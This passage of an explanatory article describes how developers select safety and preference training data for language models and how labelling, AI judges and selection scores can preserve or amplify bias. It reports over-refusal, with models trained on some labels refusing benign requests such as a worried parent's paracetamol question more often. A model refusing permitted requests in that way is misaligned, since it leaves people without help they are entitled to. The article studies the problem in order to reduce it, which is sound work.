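# Bias in the Selection of Safety and Preference Training Data for Language Models

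## How examples are selected for safety and preference training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, but this stage doesn't teach it to treat dangerous requests differently from harmless ones. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which includes good answers to imitate, comparisons between better and worse answers, and refusals. People judge some of these examples, other language models judge many more, and automatic rules determine which ones are used for training. If the people are biased, for example toward longer answers or against any question that mentions drugs, the rules may remove that bias, preserve it or make it worse.

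The method goes back to InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote model answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing model outputs for a set of about 33,000. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions then guided the training of the language model. People preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues claimed only that the procedure fits the model to what a particular set of people said they preferred, chiefly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not to human values at large.

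### One question, from prompt to training pair

A nurse might ask how many paracetamol tablets it takes to damage an adult's liver, but so might a parent who has just found an open packet, or someone in despair. A borderline medical question like this may enter the pool of candidate examples because a user asked it, a contractor wrote it, or a language model was prompted to generate it.

The model in training then produces several answers. Answer A gives the daily limit printed on the packet, explains that liver damage can begin before any symptoms, and tells the reader to ring a poisons line now if anyone has gone over the limit. Answer B is a one-sentence refusal. Answer C is only a number, and answer D is a long lecture on liver health that never answers the question.

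A labeller, meaning a person who judges training examples, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. An AI judge, a language model prompted to grade examples, can do the same job. Suppose three labellers compare answer A with answer B, which is a refusal. Two choose A, and the third chooses B because the question might come from a person at risk. The developer merges the three verdicts, often by majority, into a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. The pair does not record the third labeller's concern.

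The last step is the filter, which is any rule that keeps, drops, reweights or relabels examples before training. It usually computes a number called the selection score for each pair and compares it with a threshold. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering with an outside reward model or an off-the-shelf language model as the dominant practice. If such a model rates response A at 4.1 and response B at 3.9, and the developer wants a gap of at least one point, the filter drops the pair along with the labellers' work on it.

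### What training does with the pair

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce answer A, without comparing it to another answer. This training raises the probability of each word in A given the words before it. The model learns whatever A contains, including its length and tone.

A reward model does use the comparison. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and it learns from preference pairs to give the chosen answer the higher number. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

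P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

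The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. "Chosen" therefore marks the better of two answers, which may still be a bad one. This matters a great deal in safety data, where the chosen answer may be unsafe. In the public dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the label marks the safer of two answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked 43,452 of the dataset's pairs with the model GPT-4o-mini, which classed 82.2 percent of the chosen answers as unsafe.

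*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can serve as its own reward model, so direct preference optimization, or DPO, doesn't need a separate one. The model's implicit score for an answer is β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference. With these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, ordinary training on the preference pairs makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

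A pair's weight in training depends on how strongly the model's current scores disagree with its label, so a wrong label can have more influence than a correct one. Suppose the model already scores A 2 points above B. If the labeller correctly marks A as chosen, the pair gets a weight of about 0.12. If the labeller marks B by mistake, the pair gets 0.88, about seven times as much. Developers can't simply remove the weighting, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it can make the model's output degenerate.

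### Five places where selection can distort

Selection happens at five points: the choice of prompts, the choice of candidate answers, the choice of labellers, the merging of labels, and the filtering of labelled data.

The prompts determine which situations the model learns about. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts, which were mostly in English, from customers using one OpenAI web interface. They accepted no more than 200 from each user, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the set. A skewed set of prompts can teach the model a false rule even when every label is correct. If questions about paracetamol doses appear only alongside open statements of suicidal intent, refusing will always be correct in training, and the model will also refuse a nurse who asks about a dose.

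Selection is limited to the candidate answers, so when all four evade the question, the most graceful evasion is chosen. The wording of the chosen answer also matters, even when the decision to refuse is the same. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared training on refusals written by people with training on refusals the model itself had produced under a special instruction. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them inflated its refusal rate and made it lose earlier skills. The self-generated refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without those side effects.

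Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement among labellers about safety: people misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the written policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values about harm. AI judges have biases too. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares a fixed rule with an AI judge on the same pool of 9,060 candidate answers and finds that they produce different preference pairs. The source of the labels can also increase refusals of benign requests without measurably improving safety. In one of the paper's comparisons, on 465 pairs, models trained on the judge's labels refused 45.58 percent of benign requests, against 40.47 percent for models trained on what the paper calls prompt-shared labels, while refusals of toxic requests hardly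 differed (84.76 and 85.01 percent).

Merging labellers' judgements discards the reasons behind them. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, a majority vote treats a careless labeller and one with a principled objection alike, and outvotes both. Developers also merge AI judgements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked several strong language models for repeated judgements, then pooled the answers within each model and across models to dilute the bias of any single one. That should help, but it can't do much about a bias the models all share.

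Filtering changes the mix of examples that remain. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs from two public datasets. This rule discards pairs in which both answers are harmful, but also those in which both are safe. In the second dataset, HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected answers were safe, so the filter removed most of that dataset. In the paracetamol example, answer A and the refusal are both safe, so the filter would drop the comparison that would teach a model not to refuse a worried parent.

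### How developers select safety data now

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a full selection pipeline, including its thresholds, for a family of Japanese and English models. The developers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write the reasoning and final answers for most of the supervised fine-tuning data. They were more cautious with AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset, keeping its original answers and generating only the reasoning. gpt-oss-120b then graded the material on five dimensions, and the developers' rule was to keep only samples with full marks on all five.

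For DPO, they sampled four answers to each prompt and had gpt-oss-120b score them, using a scale of 1 to 5 for safety prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one, so an AI judge supplied every preference label. They kept a safety pair only if the chosen answer scored above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. To limit any preference for length, they also dropped pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens (word pieces) as the other. Of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller model, 1,193 (under one percent) came from the source dedicated to safety.

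These thresholds keep only the questions on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. If the four paracetamol answers score 4, 4, 4 and 4, there is no gap between them from which to form a pair, so the prompt is dropped. If they score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the prompt is dropped because even the best answer scores too low. Because one model wrote most of the fine-tuning answers, graded them and later ranked the candidates, any bias it has can enter the data at each of these steps.

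Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger operation for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. A model receives the company's safety policy along with a request and writes several candidate answers with reasoning. An AI judge discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse benign ones, and another model rewrites the remaining answers so that their reasoning no longer repeats the policy. The developers repeated the cycle, each time searching for prompts that made the latest model fail and adding them to the data. Safety examples made up 1.6 percent of the fine-tuning set for the model that specialised in safety and alignment.

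In the reinforcement learning that followed, an AI judge supplied the reward. It received extra context when needed, such as the real intent behind a disguised request. Prompts came from Reflection AI's own generators, from outside vendors with human-curated data, and from red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The developers mixed one harmless task with every five harmful ones and dropped tasks the model already handled reliably. During this stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later stage, which merged this model with one trained for general capability, restored most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals. The five-to-one mix may well have contributed to the initial shift toward refusal, but the company did not test its effect separately.

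*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5, which also uses an AI judge. A reasoning model with access to the written safety policy removed unsafe answers from the fine-tuning data. In reinforcement learning, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A curt refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness would get a reward of 0.3, while an equally safe answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness would get 0.9.

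People still take part in the process. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers, but does not give their share of the labelling. Liu and colleagues had people verify labels in a first stage that covered about one million pairs, but used no people in the second stage, which covered tens of millions.

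### Random error, systematic error and the three verdicts

Random errors are wrong labels that follow no pattern, such as those made when a labeller is tired or clicks on the wrong side. Suppose these errors affect one pair in ten, and 73 percent of careful labels would favour A. The recorded share falls to about 68 percent. This is still well above half, so a reward model with enough data will rank A first, but by a smaller margin than it should.

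Systematic error, also called labelling bias, follows a pattern in the examples. Suppose B is the longer answer and labellers treat the extra length as worth 1.5 points. A's true lead of 1 point becomes a deficit of 0.5, the formula gives A a 38 percent chance of being preferred, and the reward model learns to rank B above A. Ten times as many labels would only increase the model's confidence in that ranking. In 2008, Reidsma and Carletta showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning on hand-labelled language data tolerates a good deal of disagreement that looks like noise, but picks up patterned disagreement just as it picks up the real patterns. Performance figures then overstate how well the model does, because the test labels contain the same pattern.

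Measuring how a filter changes a bias requires a second set of labels, called reference labels, made with more care or by other people. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs where one answer is longer, the original labels mark the longer answer as better 60 percent of the time and the reference labels do so 50 percent of the time. The bias is then 10 percentage points. Suppose a filter keeps 600 of these pairs, and the reference labels for them still mark the longer answer as better half the time. If the original labels for those 600 pairs now do so 52 percent of the time, the filter has removed most of the bias, leaving 2 points. If the figure is still 60 percent, the filter has reproduced the bias, and if it is 70 percent, the filter has amplified it.

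Both figures have to be calculated from the pairs that survive filtering. A filter might keep pairs in which the longer answer really is better, which would make long chosen answers more common without increasing bias. Someone who only counted the long chosen answers would wrongly report amplification.

Whether a filter corrects bias can also depend on the policy behind the reference labels. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour required a refusal if the prompt sought something too close to instructions for wrongdoing. The newer policy considers whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, and it permits general information that the older one ruled out. A filter that drops pairs in which a refusal beat a careful general answer therefore removes a bias towards refusal if the reference labels follow the newer policy, but discards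 correct data if they follow the older one.

Checking a filter against reference labels will not reveal errors that the labels share. Reflection AI measures its model's published refusal rates with a setup similar to the judge that supplied the training reward, so the results would not show an error common to both. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses a different model, GPT-5.4, for its final safety scores, which guards against errors specific to gpt-oss-120b but not against errors the two models share. Human reference labels are not always independent of AI either, since the people who checked pairs for Liu and colleagues could consult language models as long as they made the final judgement themselves.

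## The scores used to select examples

Every selection score depends on someone's judgement of what a good answer looks like. That judgement may come from the labellers who marked the pair, from other labellers whose ratings trained a reward model, or from whoever chose the few examples that a gradient method compares with all the rest. If that source shares the labellers' bias, the filter is unlikely to correct it. Some scores also favour certain answers because of how they are calculated.

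### Agreement, margins and grades

Labeller agreement is the share of labellers who gave the majority verdict. In the paracetamol example, two of three labellers chose the careful answer over the refusal, so the pair scores 0.67, and a developer who keeps only unanimous pairs drops it. The score uses only the original labellers' judgements. It works well against random error. If each of three labellers errs independently one time in ten, all three will be wrong on about one pair in a thousand.

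Agreement between labellers offers no such protection against a bias they share. In the earlier example of length bias, a labeller had a 62 percent chance of choosing the longer, worse answer. Three such labellers, judging independently, will be unanimous on about three pairs in ten, and in just over 80 percent of those they will have chosen the longer answer. A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs therefore makes the bias worse. It also discards pairs on which people disagree for principled reasons, such as the third labeller's worry about a person at risk.

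The reward margin is a separate reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. A large positive margin strongly supports the label, a margin near zero means that the two answers score about the same, and a negative margin means that the rejected answer scores higher. The one-point rule described earlier filters examples by this margin.

For safety data, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) combines a minimum gap with a limit on the chosen answer's own risk, much like the two thresholds of the LLM-jp-4 developers. With S as a risk score, where higher means riskier, the filter keeps a pair only if

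|S(rejected) − S(chosen)| > τ_margin and S(chosen) < τ_winner

A reward margin reflects the judgement of the people or models whose labels trained the reward model. If they valued extra length at 1.5 points, the reward model probably will too. A longer answer that is truly better by 0.5 then gets a margin of 2 and passes a one-point threshold. A shorter answer that is truly better by 2 gets a margin of 0.5, and the filter drops the pair. When the reward model and the label disagree, either could be wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran a reward model over public DPO datasets and found that, in most task categories, the model scored the rejected answer higher in a non-negligible share of pairs. The paper takes this as support for filtering by reward, but the same finding would appear if the labels were right and the reward model were biased.

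The DPO implicit reward gap applies the implicit score from direct preference optimization to both answers and subtracts:

Δr = β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The probability π comes from a selector model after preference training, and π_ref from the same model before it. The gap measures how far preference training moved the selector model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It therefore reflects the judgement of whoever labelled the selector model's own preference data.

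Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by this gap and keep the tenth with the smallest values. They reason that the model finds pairs with gaps near zero hard, and that DPO gives these pairs more weight in training than pairs with large positive gaps. But the ranking uses the signed gap, not its absolute size, so it puts pairs with negative gaps first, where the selector model favours the rejected answer. Qi and colleagues call such gaps undesirable, and their argument depends on well-labelled data having few of them. In a dataset with many wrong labels, the rule would select the errors. It would also select correct labels that go against a bias of the selector model, which could be useful, but the score doesn't distinguish these from the errors.

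Answer length also affects the gap, because the implicit reward adds up one term for each token, so longer answers can accumulate larger scores in either direction. In the Skywork preference dataset, the average chosen answer had 2,057 tokens before selection and 2,198 after, and the rejected answers grew by a similar 7 percent. Qi and colleagues tried dividing each reward by the answer's length, but reward models trained on the resulting data were slightly less accurate (74.2 against 75.9 percent on a standard benchmark), so they kept the raw version. They also acknowledge that a biased selector model can pass its bias to the selected data. Three different selector models gave data of about equal quality, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on the particular features of one model, but this is little evidence about a bias that all three share.

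An AI judge's grade can also serve as a selection score, as with the 1-to-5 scale used by the LLM-jp-4 developers. The preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, likewise consist of the responses with the best and worst automatic grades. These grades reflect partly the judgement of whoever wrote the judge's instructions and partly the habits the judging model acquired in its own training.

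A judge's score for the content of an example may not predict how training on it will affect the model, which is what a developer cares about. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) both start from the finding that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when no training example looks harmful, and that content filters and AI judges struggle to flag the data responsible. Zhang and colleagues argue that selecting preference data by outside scores treats quality as a property of the data and overlooks that a pair's usefulness may depend on the model being trained.

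### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a small validation set would change if one training example counted slightly more. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, adapted it to reward models. The score of a preference pair d is

I(d) = −∇L_valᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

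The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, ∇ℓ(d), is the gradient of the loss on the pair, a list with one entry for each parameter of the reward model, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained model. Its inverse converts the example's gradient into a shift of the parameters. The shift is small in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters, and larger where it constrains them less. The first factor, ∇L_val, is the gradient of the validation loss and converts the parameter shift into a change in that loss. The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters against the gradient.

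With a single parameter, the matrices become ordinary numbers. If the validation gradient is 2, the Hessian is 6 and the pair's gradient is −3, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight raises the validation loss, while a negative one means that it lowers the loss. A filter would therefore remove this pair or reverse its label. If the Hessian were 60, the rest of the data would constrain the parameter ten times more strongly, and the influence would be 0.1.

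The validation set determines which training pairs count as helpful or harmful, so its designer can target a particular bias. To find labels that reward length, Min and colleagues assembled 2,629 pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and short. To find labels that reward flattery, they used 171 pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and objective. A training pair that rewards padding should raise the loss on the set of short answers, but the same pair could count as helpful if the validation set came from labellers who like long answers. When Min and colleagues tested the method on labels they had deliberately biased, it detected them better than GPT-4o did.

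The main practical obstacle is the computation and memory required. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an approximation that needs only products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

A more basic objection is that the derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, which large language models don't have. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, give this as one reason to prefer a simpler score. Scores also depend on when they are measured. *TAKE* (2026) examines self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, and notes that a fully trained model has near-zero gradients on the clean examples it has fitted. Hard and mislabelled examples still have large gradients, so they dominate the ranking. This may help a developer find label errors,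 but a score taken only at the end of training doesn't distinguish mislabelled examples from unusual examples with correct labels.

### Gradient similarity

Without the Hessian, what remains is a comparison of two gradients. A single training step on example z changes the loss on a validation example z′ by roughly

−η · (∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′))

where η is the learning rate and the dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step lowers the validation loss. The sign convention is therefore the reverse of the one for influence functions: high similarity to a good validation example marks a helpful training example.

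*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turned this relation into a selection method for supervised fine-tuning. The method first trains a model for four epochs on a random 5 percent of the data and saves a copy after each epoch. For every candidate example and every saved copy, it computes the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would make, and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. It compares these updates with the average gradient of the validation examples for each task, adds up the similarities over the saved copies, and keeps the highest-scoring 5 percent of about 270,000 candidates. For one benchmark, a question-answering test in nine languages, the validation set had only nine examples, so these nine determined which roughly 13,500 examples the model would learn from.

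Safety filters reverse the procedure and remove the examples whose gradients match unsafe behaviour. Reddy and colleagues applied this method to all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Their target was the set of answers marked unsafe in SafeRLHF. To save computation, they took gradients only from the last four blocks of the network and stored 64 numbers per layer. They also dropped the curvature correction, because filtering requires only a ranking of the examples, not an exact estimate of their effect. They then removed the fifth of the data closest to the target. An automated attack succeeded up to 22 percent less often against models trained on the rest, and the filter outperformed an AI judge. However, removing a fixed share deletes nearly 188,000 examples whether or not the dataset contains that many risky ones.

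GradShield, by Hu and colleagues, is designed for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and it sets its filtering threshold from that data. If the fine-tuned model passes a safety test, the filter does nothing. If it fails, the method scores each example, fits a statistical distribution to the scores, removes the examples in the risky tail and repeats the test, adjusting the threshold if safety or usefulness is still too low. In their experiments, the attack success rate stayed below 6 percent. The score compares an example's gradient with that of a proxy for safety, which is how strongly the model tends to begin its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal rather than compliance. The method needs a proxy because the usual safety ratings have no gradient, but this one measures safety narrowly.

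### Why raw gradients favour short answers

Developers usually define an example's loss as the average over the tokens of its answer, so the gradient is an average too. This averaging creates a bias that doesn't come from the labellers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, traced it to two positions in the answer. The first token has a high loss because there are many ways to begin and the model has no earlier words of the answer to go on. In a short answer, the end-of-text marker also has a high loss, because the model has learned mostly from longer answers and assigns a low probability to stopping so soon. These high losses raise the average more in a short answer than in a long one, because a short answer has fewer tokens.

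Two of the paracetamol answers show the effect, using invented losses for illustration. Answer C, the bare number, has four tokens including the end marker. Its first token has a loss of 6, the two in the middle have 1 each and the end marker has 8, for a total of 16 and an average of 4. Answer A, the careful one, has 40 tokens. The first has a loss of 6 and the other 39 have 1 each, including the end marker, which is easy to predict after a complete answer. The total is 45 and the average is about 1.1.

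To keep the arithmetic simple, let the size of each answer's gradient equal its average loss. The developer compares both answers with a good validation example whose gradient has size 1. A's gradient points more nearly in the same direction, with a cosine of 0.6, while C's cosine is 0.3. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.) The dot product multiplies size by cosine:

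A: 1.125 × 0.6 ≈ 0.68

C: 4 × 0.3 = 1.2

C gets the higher score, so the filter keeps it ahead of A, although nobody expressed a preference for short answers. If a safety filter removed the highest-scoring examples, the same inflation would strip short answers from the data.

In Wang and colleagues' data, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had average losses between 2 and 12, while answers of 40 tokens or more had average losses between 1 and 4. Xia and colleagues found that selecting by raw dot products produced examples whose answers averaged 11 to 20 tokens, depending on the benchmark, compared with 105 for a random selection. On two of three benchmarks, models trained on the selected data did worse than models trained on randomly selected data.

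The high risk scores of short answers were an artefact, at least in this dataset. Wang and colleagues sorted examples into groups by length and trained a model on each group. The group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, produced the lowest attack success rate, at 1.82 percent.

Xia and colleagues suggest another reason why longer answers have smaller gradients, one that doesn't depend on particular token positions. If each token's gradient were a common direction plus independent noise, averaging over more tokens would cancel more of the noise and leave a smaller gradient. They doubt that the noise is independent, since the words in an answer are related, but the explanation fits the steady decline in gradient size they observed as answers grew longer.

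### Repairs, and what they leave

LESS corrects the problem by dividing out the size of both gradients, which turns the dot product into a cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

In the example, A now scores 0.6 and C scores 0.3, so A correctly ranks above C. *ClusterUCB* (2025) normalizes gradients for the same reason. With cosines, the average length of the answers that Xia and colleagues selected for a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning rose from 19 to 101 tokens, and accuracy rose from 37.4 to 41.5 percent. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the selected answers stayed short, at 15 tokens, but accuracy still rose from 47.3 to 50.2 percent. The correct answers on that benchmark are single letters, so short training answers may suit it. Cosines remove the advantage of larger gradients without forcing the selection toward any particular length.

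SQSD, the risk score of Wang and colleagues, normalizes at a finer level. It relies on two directions in the space of the model's parameters. The safety direction is the change in the parameters when the developers train the model on safe preferences, and the danger direction is the change when they train a copy on harmful answers. For each module m (one weight matrix in the network), the score takes the update ΔW_m that the example would cause, scales it to size 1, and measures how much further it points toward danger than toward safety:

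SQSD_m = (ΔW_m/‖ΔW_m‖) · V_danger,m − (ΔW_m/‖ΔW_m‖) · V_safety,m

The directions V also have size 1. The total score is the sum over all modules, and a filter would drop the examples with the highest totals.

SQSD normalizes each module separately, so it weights them equally. A single cosine for the whole network gives more weight to modules with larger updates. If an example's update has size 10 in one module and size 1 in another, the larger accounts for 99 percent of the squared length, and the cosine depends almost entirely on it. A weakness of SQSD is that the score varies with the state of the model used to compute it. Wang and colleagues usually used the state most sensitive to safety, but switched to a lower-ranked one when the first choice failed to predict the loss of safety consistently. A developer without measurements of that loss wouldn't know when to switch.

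Scaling gradients to the same size leaves differences in their directions. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, used LESS with cosine similarity to choose data for seven benchmarks at once and found that typical scores differed greatly between benchmarks. LESS gives each training example its highest score on any task, so tasks with generally high scores dominate the selection. The multiple-choice benchmark had the highest average score and received the largest share of the data, yet selecting for it brought little or no gain over randomly chosen data.

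Their method, BIDS, puts the scores in a table with a row for each training example and a column for each validation example, and rescales every column:

A_norm = (A − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the column. A score of 0.0010 in a column with mean 0.0008 and standard deviation 0.0001 becomes 2. A score of 0.0003 in a column with mean 0.0001 and standard deviation 0.00005 becomes 4, so the example that looked weaker now ranks higher. BIDS then picks examples one at a time. At each step it compares every candidate with the average of those already chosen and adds the one with the largest improvement on any validation example, which steers the choice toward tasks the selection has neglected. With a tenth of the data, the average over the seven benchmarks was 46.0 percent for BIDS, 44.4 for LESS and 44.9 for random selection.

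Dai and colleagues also found that influence was still related to length. Across six of the seven benchmarks, average influence was higher where the validation answers were shorter, with a correlation of −0.77. Within a single benchmark there was no clear pattern, and across all individual validation examples the correlation was only −0.08, so length can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that averaging over tokens distorts the direction of a gradient as well as its size. They did not study safety data, but a validation set that mixes one-sentence refusals with long, careful answers could select mainly for refusals unless the developer rescales the scores.

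*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) used influence scores to pick the top 1,000 examples from a pool that combined mathematics problems with general instructions. In both runs reported, all 1,000 were mathematics problems, and their prompts covered a much narrower range of lengths than those in a random sample. Reserving half the places for each source restored the mix. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) found that gradients varied widely between versions of the same example that differed only in wording or formatting. Two labellers' answers with the same content could therefore get different scores because their layouts differed. The paper reduces this variation by taking gradients from a single, more consistent layer.

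### Internal representations and learned weights

Scoring an example by the network's internal activations as it reads the text takes less computation than using gradients. LARF, the method of Li and colleagues, first looks for the layer that matters most for refusing. It scales each layer's weights up or down by 10 or 20 percent and counts how many harmless but suspicious-looking prompts the model then refuses. The layer where scaling changes this count the most is the safety-sensitive one, which was the 13th in two Llama models and the 18th in a Qwen model.

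The method then needs two small comparison sets that share the same harmful instructions. One pairs them with refusals and the other with harmful answers. LARF averages the safety-sensitive layer's output over each set, to get r_safe and r_unsafe, and scores a new example with output r as

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

An example with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.2, and the filter removes the examples with the highest scores. The benefit of filtering varied across tests. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on programming data, the attack success rate was 22 percent after LARF filtering and 28 percent after random selection. For Llama 3.1 on mathematics data, it was 14.5 percent with both methods. LARF took half an hour to process a standard dataset on a single processor.

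The score depends on a judgement about what to include in the comparison sets. Every safe example in them is a refusal, and every unsafe one complies with the request, so the score may partly measure compliance. The sets contain no answer like Answer A in the paracetamol example, which complies carefully and for good reason. The score also depends on which model processes the examples. *DataShield* (2026) warns that data with a low estimated risk for one model may still weaken another, and combines the internal representations of several models to find shared risks.

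SEAL learns the selection itself. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give every fine-tuning example an adjustable weight and set up two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model on the weighted data. The outer loop changes the weights so that the model coming out of the inner loop has a low loss on a separate set of safe examples:

choose ω to minimize the average of ℓ(θ*(ω); safe example), where θ*(ω) minimizes the average of σ_i(ω) · ℓ(θ; example i)

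Here ω stands for the adjustable numbers, σ_i(ω) for the resulting weight of example i, and θ*(ω) for the model trained with those weights. Finishing the inner loop after every change of weights would take far too long, so SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side. The first learns from both the safe examples and the weighted data, and the second from the weighted data alone. If an example has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 1.2 in the second, learning the safe examples has made it harder to fit, and its weight goes down. The weight goes up if the loss is lower in the first copy. At the end, SEAL keeps a fixed percentage of the examples, choosing those with the highest weights.

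The quality of the safe dataset thus limits the quality of the selection, which measures any conflict with that dataset. Such a conflict could involve style as well as safety. Shen and colleagues report win rates 8.5 and 9.7 percent higher than with random selection on two models. Li and colleagues, who used a general instruction dataset as the safe set, got mixed results with SEAL. On Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 3.5 points lower than with random selection for programming data, but 7 points higher for medical questions.

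SEAL also has a version that saves memory by leaving out the second copy, on the assumption that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly. An example's weight then depends only on the first copy's loss, so examples with a high loss rank lower regardless of how safe they are. If the loss spikes that Wang and colleagues describe also occur here, this version would rank short answers lower, whereas raw gradient similarity ranks them higher.

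| Score | Source of judgement | Known distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller agreement | The original labellers | Strengthens shared biases; drops principled disagreement |
| Reward margin | The labels that trained the reward model | Larger margins for pairs that fit the reward model's own bias |
| DPO implicit reward gap | The preference data behind the selector model | Keeping the smallest gaps gathers disputed labels and longer answers |
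| AI judge's grade | The judging model and its written instructions | Reflects what an example says and can miss its effect in training |
| Influence function | The validation set | Hard or mislabelled examples can dominate late in training |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | The validation examples, sometimes fewer than ten | Favours short answers unless normalized; some tasks dominate even then |
| SQSD | The safe and harmful data behind its two directions | Favours short answers unless normalized; varies with the state of the model |
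| LARF | Sets of refusals and harmful answers | May count compliance as risk; depends on the scoring model |
| SEAL | The chosen safe dataset | The memory-saving version lowers the weight of any example that is hard to fit |

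## Theory of when a filter can correct its labellers

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 preference pairs, and careful reference labels favour the longer answer in 600 of them and the shorter answer in 400. The labellers get all 600 right but choose the longer answer in 300 of the other 400, so 30 percent of all the labels are wrong. A developer trains a scorer on these labels and drops every pair where the scorer and the label disagree.

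The rule "longer wins" matches 900 of the 1,000 labels, while the true pattern matches only 700, so training pushes the scorer toward the false rule. A scorer that has learned this rule disagrees with the labels only on the 100 pairs where the labellers correctly chose the shorter answer, and the filter drops those pairs. Of the 900 pairs that remain, 300 (33 percent) have the wrong label, and all 900 labels favour the longer answer. The bias grows from 30 points (90 percent of labels favour the longer answer, compared with 60 percent of reference labels) to 33 points (100 percent compared with 67 percent). If the filter reversed the 100 labels instead of dropping them, 40 percent of the labels in the dataset would be wrong.

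If the same number of errors are scattered at random, about 180 fall on pairs in which the longer answer is better and 120 on the rest. "Longer wins" then matches only 540 labels, while the true pattern still matches 700. A scorer that learned the true pattern would disagree with exactly the 300 wrong labels, so the filter would leave the 700 correct ones. The scorer must be flexible enough to represent the true pattern, but not so flexible that it memorises individual labels, because a scorer that has memorised every label never disagrees with any of them.

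### Conditions for correction

A filter can correct its labellers if their errors are random or if it has information from outside their labels. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, set out the mathematics behind this. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, a learner can find the best classifier from the noisy labels alone, without knowing the error rate. If the chance depends on the example and its true label, they prove that, with high probability,

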